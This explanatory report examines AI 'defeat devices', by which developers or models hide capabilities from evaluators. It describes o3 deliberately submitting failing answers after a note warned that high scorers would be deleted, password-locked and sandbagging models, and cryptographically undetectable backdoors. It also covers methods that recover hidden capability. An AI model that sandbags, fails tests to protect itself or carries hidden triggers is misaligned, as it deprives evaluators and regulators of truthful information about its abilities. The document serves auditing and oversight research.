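| Oversight signature | Signs of monitoring or assessment | Do worse when the prompt mentions an evaluation |

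The change in behaviour can lower performance, as when the model hides a skill or refuses to answer. It can also raise performance, through better answers or a display of good values, or change only the model's style. A developer benefits from lower performance on a test for dangerous capabilities and from higher performance on a public leaderboard. Ferrara's opening example is a leaderboard case from 2025, in which Meta entered a version of Llama 4 Maverick different from the one it released.

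A mechanism's origin is "engineered" if an operator deliberately put it in and "emergent" if it arose in training. Ferrara plots thirty published cases, of which nineteen are emergent and eleven are engineered. Only one of the engineered cases hides a capability, and it involves a model that researchers built for an experiment.

These figures are a poor guide to how common defeat devices are, and some of the labels are doubtful. Ferrara classifies password-locked fine-tuning as "weakly emergent", although it involves researchers deliberately training a model to hide a skill. Four of the engineered cases concern censorship, such as Chinese models that refuse the same political questions more often in Chinese than in English. This is a hidden difference in how the models treat two audiences, but neither audience is necessarily an evaluator.

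A defeat device is strongly emergent if it arises without the operator's training choices steering the model towards it. None of the listed devices with a metadata trigger was strongly emergent, which makes sense because a model sees an account number or a request header only if the developer's software passes it on. For an investigator, a drop in performance that depends on the account is therefore better evidence of deliberate design than one that depends on the wording of the question.

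### Leaving out intent

None of the three conditions depends on what the developer intended. Ferrara follows the American and European car regulations in this respect. Underperformance, by contrast, counts as sandbagging only if it is strategic.

Without an intent requirement, a regulator can prove its case from the model's outputs. It doesn't need memos or a cooperative engineer, and destroying documents, as Volkswagen employees did, gains a company nothing. But the definition then also covers a developer that trained its model in good faith and ended up with behaviour nobody intended. If finding such behaviour amounts to admitting a violation, developers have a reason not to look for it. The term "defeat device" adds to this problem. Ferrara prefers it to a neutral term partly because it denotes a violation in law, but that also makes it an accusation, which is awkward when nobody knows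 where the behaviour came from.

Defining a defeat device so that it requires a strategy protects honest developers and justifies heavier penalties, like those for Volkswagen's felonies, which depended on what people knew. But it also rewards deliberate ignorance, because a developer that suspects its model is failing tests on purpose and chooses not to check leaves little evidence of a strategy.

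Ferrara's suggestions for the law partly reintroduce intent. They include strict liability (liability without proof of fault) for engineered devices, which are those an operator deliberately introduced. A regulator would therefore still have to prove a deliberate act. Ferrara leaves open how liability should extend to emergent devices.

It may be best to use each standard for a different purpose. An unexplained gap could be enough to justify requiring the developer to explain it and delaying a release, while punishment would require proof of intent. American regulators treated Volkswagen roughly this way, first threatening to withhold approval and prosecuting only later.

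### Cases at the boundary

A declared refusal filter is the easiest case to classify. A model that refuses to write malware fails an evaluation task that asks for it, but it also refuses users. Ferrara doesn't count the filter as a defeat device because the operator has announced it and wants it to work the same way after release. A filter that was secretly stricter for the evaluator's account would be a defeat device.

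Developers sometimes try to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, but some methods only teach it to stop producing the material, and a little fine-tuning or an unusual prompt brings the knowledge back. The model performs as poorly for ordinary users as it does for the evaluator, so there is no gap between test and use. There is still a gap between ordinary use and C(M), the best score a realistic attacker could get. That gap matters most when the developer publishes the weights, because anyone can then do the fine-tuning. If the developer knew the removal was shallow and told the evaluator that the knowledge was gone, it lied about the model but didn't build a defeat device. It would have built one if it had suppressed only the answers to a known test.

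Deliberately weak elicitation is harder to classify. A developer could run an official test with a tenth of the token budget its customers use and a harness that loses track of long tasks. The British cyber-range test showed how much performance can depend on the token budget, so a developer could gain a lot this way. This is developer sandbagging without a defeat device, because only the people who chose the setup need to know it is a test, and nothing in the model or the service detects it.

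Stretching Ferrara's conditions to cover weak elicitation, by treating the harness as the property π, would make them too broad. Every evaluation uses a setup that differs from some users', so whether a test met the conditions would depend on whether the developer concealed the difference. Publishing the budget and harness would declare it, but anyone who ran a limited test and described it badly would fall under suspicion. The remedies also differ, since an outside evaluator can overcome weak elicitation by doing its own, but that might not remove a trigger.

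In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public model with safeguards, alongside Claude Mythos 5, which had fewer. According to jc-aiwiki, a personal wiki, most of the evaluations in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the company's report on the models' abilities and risks, used Mythos 5 without the public version's safeguards. The tested system was therefore not the one most people got, but the difference raised the danger scores, whereas a defeat device on a danger test would lower them. For a customer choosing a model by its benchmark scores, the same difference could make the public model look better than it is, so whether something counts as a defeat device always depends on a particular φ.

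Finally, a model may learn to fail tests without anyone teaching it to. In a 2025 experiment by OpenAI and Apollo Research, OpenAI's o3 took a chemistry test that came with a hidden note stating that high-scoring models would be deleted. According to IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness*, the model worked out the correct answers and then submitted a failing set. Ferrara's definition can include this behaviour as an emergent device, but it is not developer sandbagging, because nobody at OpenAI wanted the low score.

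That would change if a developer noticed the habit, kept quiet and sent the model to an outside evaluator. The developer would not have built the device, but it would be relying on the model's behaviour much as Volkswagen relied on its software. Because these devices can emerge in training, a dishonest developer that installed a trigger could also blame training for it.

### Companies that treated their examiners differently

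Uber began operating in Portland, Oregon, without permits in December 2014. City officers posed as passengers to catch its drivers, and Uber identified the officers with a program called Greyball. Greyball used location, phone model, payment card details and social media profiles, according to Consumerist's *Uber Also Used ‘Greyball’ Software To Evade City Transportation Officials* (2017). Fortune (2017) adds that Uber could ignore or cancel requests from places near enforcement agencies. People Greyball had tagged saw a false version of the app that showed fake cars or none.

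The Portland Bureau of Transportation's *Greyball Audit Report* (2017) found that Uber had tagged 17 accounts, 16 of them belonging to government officials, and had denied officers 29 rides in two weeks. One officer booked four cars within half an hour at a concert hall, and all four drivers cancelled. Uber's general counsel had approved the program, Greyball. According to the City of Portland's auditor, Uber's defence was that Greyball denied rides to users who broke its terms of service, including people who wanted to hurt drivers. AI developers also run systems that flag suspicious accounts, for good reasons, and with little modification one of these could serve as a discriminator between evaluators and ordinary users.

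The city learned of Greyball from *The New York Times* in March 2017, and then had to find out whether Uber had stopped using it. In town, the city's officers inspect drivers by hailing cars through the app, so a company could recognise them and send its best drivers. At the airport, they walk up to cars in a waiting area without using the app. If the app were favouring inspectors, drivers should do better in town than at the airport. The bureau compared the results from April 2015 onwards and found no marked difference. This comparison is close to holding the task fixed and removing the trigger. Even so, the bureau would not say definitively that Uber had stopped, because it is "inherently difficult to prove a negative".

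Meta's conduct in Japan is less clear-cut. According to a Reuters investigation republished by Carrier Management (2025), Meta feared that Japan would make it verify every advertiser's identity, which the company estimated would cost about $2 billion worldwide and up to 4.8% of its revenue. Japanese regulators were checking for scams by searching Meta's Ad Library, a public database of its advertisements. Meta's staff worked out which keywords and celebrity names people in Japan used to find scams there, repeatedly ran the same searches and deleted the fraudulent ads they found. After a few months, they had gone four days without finding any. A prominent legislator praised the improvement, and Japan did not impose the requirement. Meta then made lists of likely search terms for other countries, which one internal document describes as "meant to mimic what regulators may search for".

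Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, replied that removing scam ads was not misleading, and that Meta had removed them from both its platforms and the library. Meta was not showing users ads that it hid from regulators, so this was not a switch like Greyball. But the searches became a poor sample of all the ads, because scams that used other words could stay up. The discrimination happened when staff chose the keywords, not when a search arrived. WordMill's plan works the same way, since it trains the model on questions the company expects the examiner to ask.

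In *Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026), Godinot, Azogagh and colleagues use the Meta case to show that audits are weak when the company can observe the queries. They also calculate how few answers a company may need to change to pass. In a fairness audit of 400 decisions, split equally between two groups, a company that exceeds the permitted difference by one percentage point can pass by changing two answers. Hiding a capability takes more changes. In the earlier example, to lower its score from 70% to 49%, the model must fail 21 tasks it could have completed.

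Hardware makers have cheated in a similar way to get better reviews. In 2001, the driver for ATI's graphics cards recognised Quake III, a game widely used as a speed test, by its file name and reduced the image quality to run it faster. Reviewers showed this by changing "quake" to "quack" in the program, which made the same game run more slowly. In 2013, reviewers found that Samsung's Galaxy S4 phone ran its graphics chip at up to 532 MHz for certain benchmark apps but 480 MHz for other software.

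### The closest known case in AI

As of early December 2026, no AI developer is publicly known to have hidden a model's capability from an outside evaluator. This is only weak evidence that none has done so, because few AI evaluators have the access they would need to notice. Uber's Greyball tool stayed secret for more than two years, and Volkswagen's emissions software for about nine.

In the closest case, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with some limits hidden from users. Requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, or copying the model's abilities could trigger a visible switch to a weaker model, Opus 4.8. For requests about developing frontier language models, however, the safeguards would "not be visible to the user", according to the system card quoted in Willison (2026). Anthropic would make Fable 5's answers less effective through methods such as changing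 the prompt, adjusting the model's internal activity or adding a small set of fine-tuned weights. It estimated that this would affect about 0.03% of traffic, according to Zvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

The disclosure was in a 319-page document, and researchers and developers objected within hours of the release, as Fortune (2026) reported. *Thoughts on Claude Fable's silent safeguards*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, points out that Anthropic's launch announcement had listed the other three categories but not this one. The essay suggests the safeguard was kept secret because people often try to get around safeguards by trial and error, and a visible warning shows them which attempts have failed. But silence prevents honest users from reporting mistakes. Anthropic reversed the policy within 48 hours, and the revised Anthropic card describes a visible switch to an Opus model.

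The hidden limits had a discriminator and a swap, but they were not a defeat device aimed at an evaluator. The subject of the request triggered them, so an outside tester using the public model would have received the same weakened answers as any other customer. A tester who missed the passage in the system card could still have underestimated how much the underlying model speeds up AI research.

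The episode also shows that Ferrara's definition does not specify whom the operator has to tell. "Concealed" should probably mean concealed from the evaluator. A developer can have a security reason to hide a trigger from users, but that reason hardly applies to an evaluator bound by confidentiality. Similarly, American car makers have to list their auxiliary devices for the EPA but not for drivers.

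In November 2026, developers again accused Claude models of sabotaging machine-learning work. According to Faisal (2026), in *Developers Accuse Claude of Quietly Sabotaging Their Research*, Anthropic denied any hidden interference and said the limits they had run into were disclosed ones that it had imposed on a narrow set of skills during training. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) notes that the company admitted hiding the June limits. The users' evidence could not settle the matter. One developer compared Claude's results on a training project with those of a Gemini model, but a difference between two models does not show that one of them treats two groups of people differently.

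### Where the comparison with cars fails

A car emits nitrogen oxides whenever its engine runs, so outsiders can measure them without the maker's cooperation. A model's ability to design a pathogen appears only when a user asks for one and works to get a good answer. Hardly any users do, and their conversations are private. Outsiders therefore usually cannot observe E_deploy[φ(M)], the deployment term in Ferrara's gap. An evaluator has to create a substitute by posing as a user, which the developer might also recognise.

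Once the engineers in California had ruled out faulty equipment, unexpected emissions also had fewer possible explanations than a low score on an AI evaluation does. A model can score badly because it refused, because the test harness broke, or because the developer updated it between two tests. Suppose, for illustration, that one developer in a hundred uses a defeat device, that the device always produces a 20-point gap, and that a tenth of honest evaluations produce the same gap by accident. Among 1,000 evaluations, there would be 10 gaps from cheating and 99 from accidents, so only about 9% of the gaps would come from cheating. A gap would therefore justify further tests, but not an accusation.

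An AI evaluator can draw a firmer conclusion from a high result than an emissions regulator can. Volkswagen could attribute high emissions on the road to unusual driving conditions. But a model can rarely complete a hard hacking task by accident, so if anyone gets it to complete 70% of the tasks, and the successes are genuine, it has the ability. The developer may still have an innocent explanation for why the model scored 30% in the evaluation, but it can no longer claim that the model is below the capability threshold.

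## Hiding a capability in the weights with a password

A developer that wants its model to score low on tests for dangerous capabilities and still sell well needs a model that can perform at two levels. Researchers showed in 2024 that ordinary fine-tuning can produce one. A password-locked model shows a capability only when the prompt contains a secret string, and otherwise acts like a weaker model. The researchers built these models to test how well an evaluator could bring out a deliberately hidden ability.

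### Two behaviours in one set of weights

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each possible answer to a prompt x. Write π_strong for the policy of a capable model and π_weak for the policy of a much weaker one. A locked model approximates both:

π_locked(x) = π_strong(x) if x contains the password

π_locked(x) = π_weak(x) if it does not

The same weights produce the model's behaviour with and without the password, so an evaluator's full copy of the weights contains the hidden ability, though the evaluator may not know it. Imitating a weaker model hides the ability better than refusing or writing nonsense, because the mistakes look like those of a model that lacks the ability.

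A password-locked model hides the capability unless the prompt contains the password, so it answers badly even when an evaluator asks a question that the developer never foresaw. Volkswagen's software similarly treated every drive as a test until it detected otherwise. But paying customers need the strong version. In an online service, the developer's software could add the password to customers' requests before they reached the model and leave it off the evaluator's. If an evaluator used an ordinary customer account, the software would add the password to their requests too.

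### Possessed, exhibited and hidden capabilities

*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (Greenblatt, Roger et al., 2024) introduced password-locked models and defines three terms. A model exhibits a capability if it gives high-quality responses across a set of inputs representative of the task. It possesses the capability if it exhibits it for some "reasonable" prompt, meaning one that doesn't itself supply the capability. For example, a reasonable prompt could ask the model to translate French words as a professional translator would, but couldn't include a French–English dictionary. A capability is hidden from someone if some prompt brings it out but that person doesn't know the prompt.

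A developer can therefore know about a capability that is hidden from an evaluator. Possession is narrower than C(M), the best score a realistic attacker could achieve, because it excludes what tools or further training could add.

A password is a clear example of a reasonable prompt. The default password in the experiment, "This problem is quite special, read it carefully!", contains no mathematics, so it can't teach a model to solve equations. If a model solves them only when the prompt includes that sentence, the ability must already be in its weights.

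### The 2024 experiment

Greenblatt and colleagues locked models on four main tasks. In the table, 7B means that a model has about seven billion weights.

| Task | Problems | Model they locked | Weak model it imitated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing code | 3,837 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Mathematics (the MATH benchmark) | 12,500 | DeepSeek Math 7B | Pythia 1B |
| Explaining errors in code | 3,726 | DeepSeek Coder 7B | Pythia 1B |
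| Multiple-choice questions (MMLU) | 15,439 | Mistral 7B | Pythia 7B |

These models were small even at the time. The researchers first trained each weak model on the task so that it would make a real attempt and give bad answers rather than irrelevant ones.

The locks worked. The locked model solved about 45% of the mathematics problems with the password and about 3% without it. On the multiple-choice questions, it scored around 60% with the password and 35% without it, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

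In the mathematics task, Greenblatt and colleagues tried to draw out the hidden ability without the password by showing the model up to ten solved problems, guessing at the password, and using two simple jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to get a model to ignore its training. Only guesses very close to the real password helped. They had made no special effort to make the model resist jailbreaks, so a more determined attacker might have got further. Still, an evaluator with black-box access and a normal amount of time would probably have reported that the model was weak.

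The trigger can be the format of the prompt instead of a secret phrase. In one variation, the model was good at mathematics in English and bad at it in Spanish with a different notation for formulas. A developer could use any difference in format it expected between evaluators' prompts and customers' prompts.

### Unlocking with good answers

The researchers then took the role of an evaluator who can fine-tune the model but doesn't know the password. They trained the locked models on problems with correct answers, leaving the password out of the prompts, and then tested them on new problems.

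For tasks with long answers, training on a single demonstration often recovered most of the hidden performance, and 512 demonstrations did little better than four. Mathematics scores returned to about 45%. A model cannot learn that much mathematics from one worked solution, so the training must have released an ability it already had.

Multiple-choice questions needed a few hundred demonstrations, probably because each one gives the model little information. Choosing one of four letters conveys at most log₂ 4 = 2 bits, while a full solution shows the model a competent answer from beginning to end. This is inconvenient for evaluators because many tests of dangerous knowledge are multiple-choice.

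Fine-tuning brought the models close to their scores with the password on every task except explaining errors in code. On that task, the strong policy had learned through trial and error to do better than the reference explanations, so training on those explanations could not recover its full performance. When the researchers instead used the strong policy's own explanations as demonstrations, which a real evaluator wouldn't have, the gap almost disappeared.

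Unlocking also spread from one subject to another. Demonstrations in algebra restored performance in geometry and number problems. For a model locked on both programming and mathematics, demonstrations in one restored performance in the other. This mostly held even when each subject had its own password, though transfer between subjects was less consistent on the multiple-choice questions. Separate passwords also hid capabilities less effectively, especially where the model couldn't easily tell the categories apart. With a different password for each difficulty level of mathematics, the model still solved about 31% of problems without the right one, compared with 4% under a single password.

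Transfer matters because an evaluator may not have expert answers to the most dangerous questions or want to write them. It doesn't need those answers if training the model on demonstrations from a safer subject also unlocks the dangerous one. But every subject in these experiments was locked. If a developer locked only pathogen design and left ordinary biology alone, training on ordinary biology might not unlock anything.

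The model also withheld its ability in a subject that the researchers had left out of the locking data, and demonstrations from that subject unlocked it no faster than usual. A developer therefore doesn't have to anticipate every topic on the test.

### When good answers are missing

When a model is more capable than the people testing it, they may have only mediocre demonstrations to train it on. Greenblatt and colleagues simulated this by training the locked models on answers from Llama 7B, an older and weaker model. The locked models ended up better than Llama 7B but often far below their scores with the password, and adding more of the same answers didn't close the gap. Anthropic had tested Claude 3 for dangerous capabilities by fine-tuning it on demonstrations from an earlier Claude, and the researchers concluded that a low score after that kind of training is weaker evidence than it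 seems.

Reinforcement learning does not require demonstrations, so the evaluator only has to recognise a good answer. The model attempts problems, a grader marks the attempts, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This method recovered most of the hidden performance in programming and in explaining errors, provided that the weak policy sometimes succeeded.

In mathematics, reinforcement learning often failed to recover the hidden capability. One method, expert iteration, had the model answer 640 problems in each round and then trained it on the best 64 answers. At a success rate of 3%, a round produces about 19 correct answers, so the other 45 are wrong. If the success rate is close to zero, there are almost no correct answers to reinforce. When the researchers made models produce random output unless given the password, reinforcement learning failed, as they expected. However,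 random output is easy to notice, and training on demonstrations still unlocked these models almost as easily as the others.

The locks might also have been easy to open because the researchers added them to finished models, and fine-tuning often makes only shallow changes. To check, they trained very small models, with 18 million weights, to apply sequences of simple functions to numbers. They locked some models after training and trained others with the lock from the start. The second group took two to four times as many demonstrations to unlock, but the number was still small. A developer using this method would also have to commit to the deception before it knew what its model could do.

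### Hiding only the dangerous part

In *AI Sandbagging*, a 2025 conference paper, van der Weij, Hofstätter and colleagues tested whether a model could fail only on dangerous subjects.

Without changing any weights, the researchers first instructed GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do worse on questions about dangerous subjects. Both models, among the best of early 2024, could do so while keeping their performance on general questions. The researchers then fine-tuned smaller models to hide dangerous knowledge unless the prompt contained a password. They trained these models on synthetic questions and tested them on WMDP, a public multiple-choice benchmark on biological, chemical and cyber weapons that they had kept out of the training. The models hid their knowledge on WMDP as well.

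An evaluator could defeat WordMill's scheme by writing new questions, but they are much less help against a model that fails a whole subject.

A dishonest developer also has to decide how badly the model should do. On a test of 400 four-option questions, a model with no knowledge scores about 25%, give or take about two percentage points (the standard deviation is √(0.25 × 0.75 / 400) ≈ 2.2%). A score of 5% would therefore reveal the deception, because the model must know many of the right answers to avoid them so reliably. Van der Weij and colleagues showed that models can be prompted or password-locked to aim for a specified score, so a developer could choose one just under the regulator's threshold.

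A strong model that fails on purpose can reach a plausible overall score but give itself away by which questions it misses. A weak model usually gets easy questions right and hard ones wrong, while the strong model may scatter its mistakes. A developer can try to hide this by making the strong model copy a weaker model's answer to each question, as Greenblatt's locked models did. Van der Weij and colleagues had only mediocre success when they tried to match a weaker model's individual answers. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) reports that a team led by the UK AI Security Institute later had Llama 3.3 70B imitate an 8B model well enough to fool testers who read its answers. However, one correct demonstration of the task restored the 70B model's full performance.

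### Later work on larger models

The models in both studies are now far behind the frontier. In 2026 Ryd and colleagues repeated the contest on a larger scale in *Removing Sandbagging in LLMs by Training with Weak Supervision*. They trained gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, to give plausible wrong answers to questions in olympiad mathematics, science and programming when instructed to. One team built the sandbagging model, knowing in full how the second team would try to undo the sandbagging. The second team had only weaker models as teachers and graders, plus ten verified answers.

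According to The Decoder's *Researchers may have found a way to stop AI models from intentionally playing dumb* (2026), fine-tuning on those ten answers alone recovered 83% to 99% of the hidden performance. With a very weak teacher, Llama 3.1 8B, and no verified answers, fine-tuning recovered only 40% in mathematics. Reinforcement learning alone almost always failed, because the model learned to write wrong answers that convinced the grader. Fine-tuning on the weak teacher's answers and then applying reinforcement learning recovered 88% to 99%. Fine-tuning got the model to start trying correct answers, which reinforcement learning could then reward.

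These results depended on the model being unable to tell training from real use. When the researchers gave it clues to the difference, it could answer correctly during training and fail again afterwards. With the weakest teacher, recovery fell from 88% to 36% in mathematics and from 99% to 60% in science. The researchers had in mind a model that sandbags for reasons of its own, but a developer could exploit the same weakness by training its model to recognise an evaluator's fine-tuning.

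Le, Tan and Williams-King (2026), in *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities*, looked at how a lock works inside the model. As a model processes a prompt, each layer produces a list of numbers h, called activations. The researchers compared the average activations when a model was answering honestly and when it was sandbagging, and took the difference as a direction v. They then replaced the part of h that lay along v with its usual value in honest answers, t*:

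h → h − (hᵀv)v + t*v

In one small model, the value along v was about −28 when locked and +68 when unlocked. As the researchers raised the value, accuracy stayed low until roughly +31, about 61% of the way from locked to unlocked, and then jumped. Deleting the signal sets the value to zero, which is only 29% of the way, and this explains why it recovered just a quarter of this model's hidden performance. Across eleven password-locked models of up to 32 billion weights, the full method recovered 94% to 101% of the gap in multiple-choice scores without changing any weights, about as much as fine-tuning did.

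An outside evaluator could not simply copy this method, because Le and colleagues found the honest values for the password-locked models by running them with the password, which an evaluator would not have. They suggest that a few honest examples could supply the values instead. The method also failed on a harder lock that uses circuit-breaking, a technique that diverts the model's internal activity every time it runs. *Eliciting Sandbagged LLM Capability via Structural Interventions on Attention-Head Functional Networks* (Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) has a similar limitation. The researchers studied models of up to 70 billion weights and recovered some suppressed performance by switching off the components whose connections changed most between honest and sandbagging runs. This lowered honest accuracy by at most 1.25 percentage points. But they could identify those components only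 because they knew how to get the same model to behave in both ways.

### What a real developer could do differently

The 2024 experiments show that a capability can be hidden behind a password. Small teams did this with openly available models and ordinary fine-tuning. A frontier developer has far more computing power and usually has an older model of its own that the new one could imitate. The older model's mistakes would look natural in its successor.

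These results are much weaker evidence about whether an evaluator could recover a hidden capability. Greenblatt and colleagues compare a laboratory hiding capabilities from auditors to Volkswagen, but they did not try to model a developer deliberately resisting examination. Such a developer might, for instance, build a model whose abilities break down when someone fine-tunes it. In a post about the paper, Roger and Greenblatt write that their elicitation results are "not very relevant" to this case, since a laboratory covering up capabilities "could probably rig fine-tuning elicitation".

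A developer could rig a fine-tuning test most easily when the evaluator fine-tunes through the developer's API. The evaluator uploads demonstrations and gets access to a model that is supposedly the result, but can't see whether the developer trained the model being tested, or did any training at all. An evaluator with its own copy of the weights does not have this problem, but few evaluators get one.

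One of the experiment's limitations may matter less when a developer hides a capability than when a model sandbags on its own. Greenblatt and colleagues warn that their locked models had practised the good behaviour directly, with the password present, so it may have been unusually accessible and easy to release. An ability that a model has never openly used could be harder to reach. But a developer hiding a commercially valuable skill needs it to work reliably for customers, so must keep it accessible too. A developer hiding something no customer wants, such as skill at designing pathogens, could make it less accessible.

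The tasks were also short, with answers that a computer could check. Dangerous-capability evaluations increasingly involve long sequences of actions, such as breaking into a simulated network. Good demonstrations of these tasks are hard to produce, and a single mistake can ruin an attempt, so recovering a hidden ability could be harder than it was in mathematics.

A password is also a risk for the developer, because engineers have to know about it and one of them could leak it. An evaluator who had the password could easily run the same tasks with and without it, and the developer would struggle to explain away a difference in the results. Without a leak, evaluators would have to find the lock themselves. The locks in these studies were simple, but cryptographers have proved, under standard assumptions, that some backdoors cannot be detected with any realistic amount of computing.

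## Backdoors that provably escape detection

In research on backdoors, one team usually hides a trigger in a model, another finds a way to detect it, and the next team hides it better. But cryptographers have proved that, for some kinds of model, a backdoor can be hidden so that no realistic detector will ever find it.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gave the first such proofs. In its example, a bank pays an outside company to train a classifier, a program that sorts inputs into categories, for loan applications. The company adds a backdoor, then sells applicants a way to get approved by changing the last few digits of the amount they request. The bank can check the model's accuracy on past applications, but altered applications are so rare that the check misses them. An evaluator who receives a model from its developer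 is in a similar position to the bank, except that the developer wants to hide a skill.

### What "undetectable" means

Let h be a model that comes out of an honest training procedure, and h̃ a model that comes out of the backdoored version. A test A examines a model and outputs 1 if it raises an alarm. The backdoor is undetectable if every efficient test satisfies

| Pr[A(h̃) = 1] − Pr[A(h) = 1] | ≤ negl(λ)

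Here λ is the security parameter, roughly the length of the secret key. "Efficient" means the test's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of λ, and negl(λ) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1 divided by any fixed power of λ. The test therefore flags honest and backdoored models about equally often.

Black-box undetectability covers tests that can only send inputs to the model and read its outputs. White-box undetectability is much stronger because it also covers tests with access to the architecture and every weight.

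A clean result from such a test barely changes the probability that a model has a backdoor. Suppose an evaluator puts that probability at 1%, and its best test clears 95% of models without a backdoor and 94% of models with one. A clean result lowers the probability only to 0.99%.

The definition compares the backdoored model with the output of one particular honest procedure, so a backdoor that is undetectable by that comparison can still be obvious when the model is compared with a different kind of honest model. Most of the proofs also assume that no efficient program can solve some mathematical problem. These assumptions are unproven, but much of modern cryptography relies on the same or similar ones.

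### Triggers that need a signature

The holder of a secret key can use it to add a digital signature to a message. Anyone can check the signature with a second key, which the holder publishes, but this key doesn't help them make signatures. Without the secret key, even someone who has seen valid signatures on many messages cannot produce one for a new message.

Goldwasser and colleagues use digital signatures to backdoor any classifier. The altered model checks whether part of each input is a valid signature on the rest. If it is, the model gives whatever answer the backdoor's owner wants, and otherwise it behaves exactly like the original. A tester querying the model would have to forge a signature to notice a difference. If one string in 2¹²⁸ were valid for a given message, a tester who tried a billion strings a second for a year would have about one chance in 10²² of finding it. The proof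 assumes only that there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to reverse.

Having the weights doesn't help anyone find a working trigger either. But the weights contain the signature checker, which Goldwasser and colleagues made no effort to disguise. An evaluator with the weights might therefore find the checker without being able to activate the backdoor, and finding it could be enough for a decision about release.

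Signatures also make the backdoor "non-replicable", meaning that people who see triggered inputs cannot make new ones. This protects a company that sells loan approvals one at a time. It would give less protection to a developer hiding a skill, because an evaluator who obtained one signed question could ask it with and without the signature and compare the answers.

The 2022 paper also proves that any neural network can be rewritten, with one extra layer and a modest increase in size, so that it computes the same outputs but gradient descent, the usual training method, leaves its weights unchanged. In principle this would defeat an evaluator who hoped to unlock a model by fine-tuning it, but the evaluator would probably notice that the training had changed nothing, which doesn't happen with ordinary models.

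### Hiding from someone who has the weights

The white-box proofs of 2022 cover much simpler models. One concerns random Fourier features, a method that produces a network with a single hidden layer, whose weights are picked at random and then fixed while training adjusts only the output layer. A dishonest trainer can draw the "random" weights from a distribution with a hidden pattern. Anyone who could efficiently tell these weights from honest ones could also solve lattice problems, which underlie much of the cryptography designed to resist quantum computers. A second proof, based on a different assumption, covers another type of network with one hidden layer.

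The trainer tampers only with the random numbers. A client could specify the data and the algorithm, demand proof that the trainer followed both exactly, and still receive a backdoored model. To rule this out, the client would have to supply the random numbers or get proof that the trainer generated them honestly. An outside evaluator of a frontier model usually arrives after training has finished, too late to supply the random numbers.

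Collins, Cumberland and colleagues (2026), in *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features*, built this backdoor with ordinary scientific software, which shows that it doesn't need specialised cryptographic tools. Their statistical tests found no difference between backdoored and clean models, but this adds little to the case for undetectability, since passing a few tests is much weaker than resisting every efficient one. They did not try to reproduce the argument from lattice problems.

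Real language models have many layers, and training adjusts nearly all of them. In *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024) constructed undetectable backdoors for such models by assuming that even an honest developer scrambles every model before handing it over, using indistinguishability obfuscation. This technique rewrites a program without changing its behaviour, and nobody can efficiently tell which of two equally large programs with the same behaviour was the original. A developer might scramble a model for legitimate reasons, such as protecting trade secrets or private training data. But a developer that scrambles its model can add a backdoor first, and even someone with the scrambled weights cannot detect it.

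The language-model version comes closest to a locked capability. The delivered model f̃ contains two complete models, f and f̂, and a hidden message in the prompt t selects between them:

f̃(t) ≈ f̂(t) if the hidden message in t meets a secret condition

f̃(t) ≈ f(t) otherwise

Kalavasis and colleagues intend f to be a well-behaved model and f̂ a malicious one. If f is instead a weak model and f̂ a strong one, the backdoored model has the same form as the password-locked model described earlier. The proof assumes a reliable way to hide messages in ordinary text, but they offer only an illustration of one, a code made of deliberate typos.

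They call their constructions "purely theoretical", and the known methods of obfuscation are far too inefficient for a commercial model. Obfuscation also conceals differences only between programs of equal size, so the honest weak model used for comparison would have to be padded to the combined size of the weak and strong models. An evaluator who received an enormous, scrambled model with poor scores would have good reason to ask for a different version.

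Obfuscation also limits defences that operate while a model is in use. *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) studies a game in which an attacker chooses a backdoored function and a defender must recognise the trigger when it arrives. With unlimited computing power, defending is exactly as hard as learning the function from examples. With realistic computing power, defending is strictly easier than learning, but it is impossible for classes of function rich enough to support obfuscation. The defender in this game can examine an input that contains the trigger, whereas an evaluator testing a model before release may never see one.

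### Deep networks with a frozen first layer

*Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, July 2026) proves a white-box result for networks of many layers without using obfuscation. "Statistically" means that even a detector with unlimited computing power would fail.

The networks must meet three conditions. The first layer is random, stays frozen during training, and compresses n input values into m, where m is smaller than n. The later layers can learn, but must roughly preserve the distances between points. The inputs are whole numbers within a fixed range, like pixel brightness values.

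The backdoor lets the developer take any input and produce a very different one that gets almost the same output. Write M_A for the honestly trained model and M_B for the backdoored one. The theorem gives two bounds:

distance(M_A, M_B) = Õ(√(m/n))

strength ≥ Ω̃( 2^(n/m) / (β√(nm)) )

The distance is the total variation distance, the largest difference in alarm rates that any test can achieve between the two models. Strength is the smallest output gap that an efficient outsider can find between two different inputs, divided by the largest gap in the developer's own pairs. A strength above 1 means the developer's pairs all have smaller gaps than any pair an efficient outsider can find. β measures how much the later layers distort distances. Õ and Ω̃ mean "at most about" and "at least about", ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

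Greater compression makes the backdoor both harder to detect and stronger. If a first layer compresses a million values into 100, √(m/n) is 0.01. Ignoring the hidden factors, the best possible test would then identify the backdoored model in 50.5% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The backdoor's strength would include a factor of 2^10,000.

The guarantee is weak at small sizes. Bogdanov and colleagues demonstrated the method on pictures of clothing with 784 pixels, which the first layer compressed to 256 values. Here √(m/n) is about 0.57, and if the bound were that size, a test could be right up to 79% of the time. They leave the exact distance in such cases for future work. In a separate experiment on a single layer with n = 100 and m = 30, the planted solution produced an output difference of about 3 × 10⁻¹⁰, compared with 0.13 for the best of three search algorithms. But they explain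 that a backdoor this strong no longer meets the statistical guarantee, although efficient tests might still miss it.

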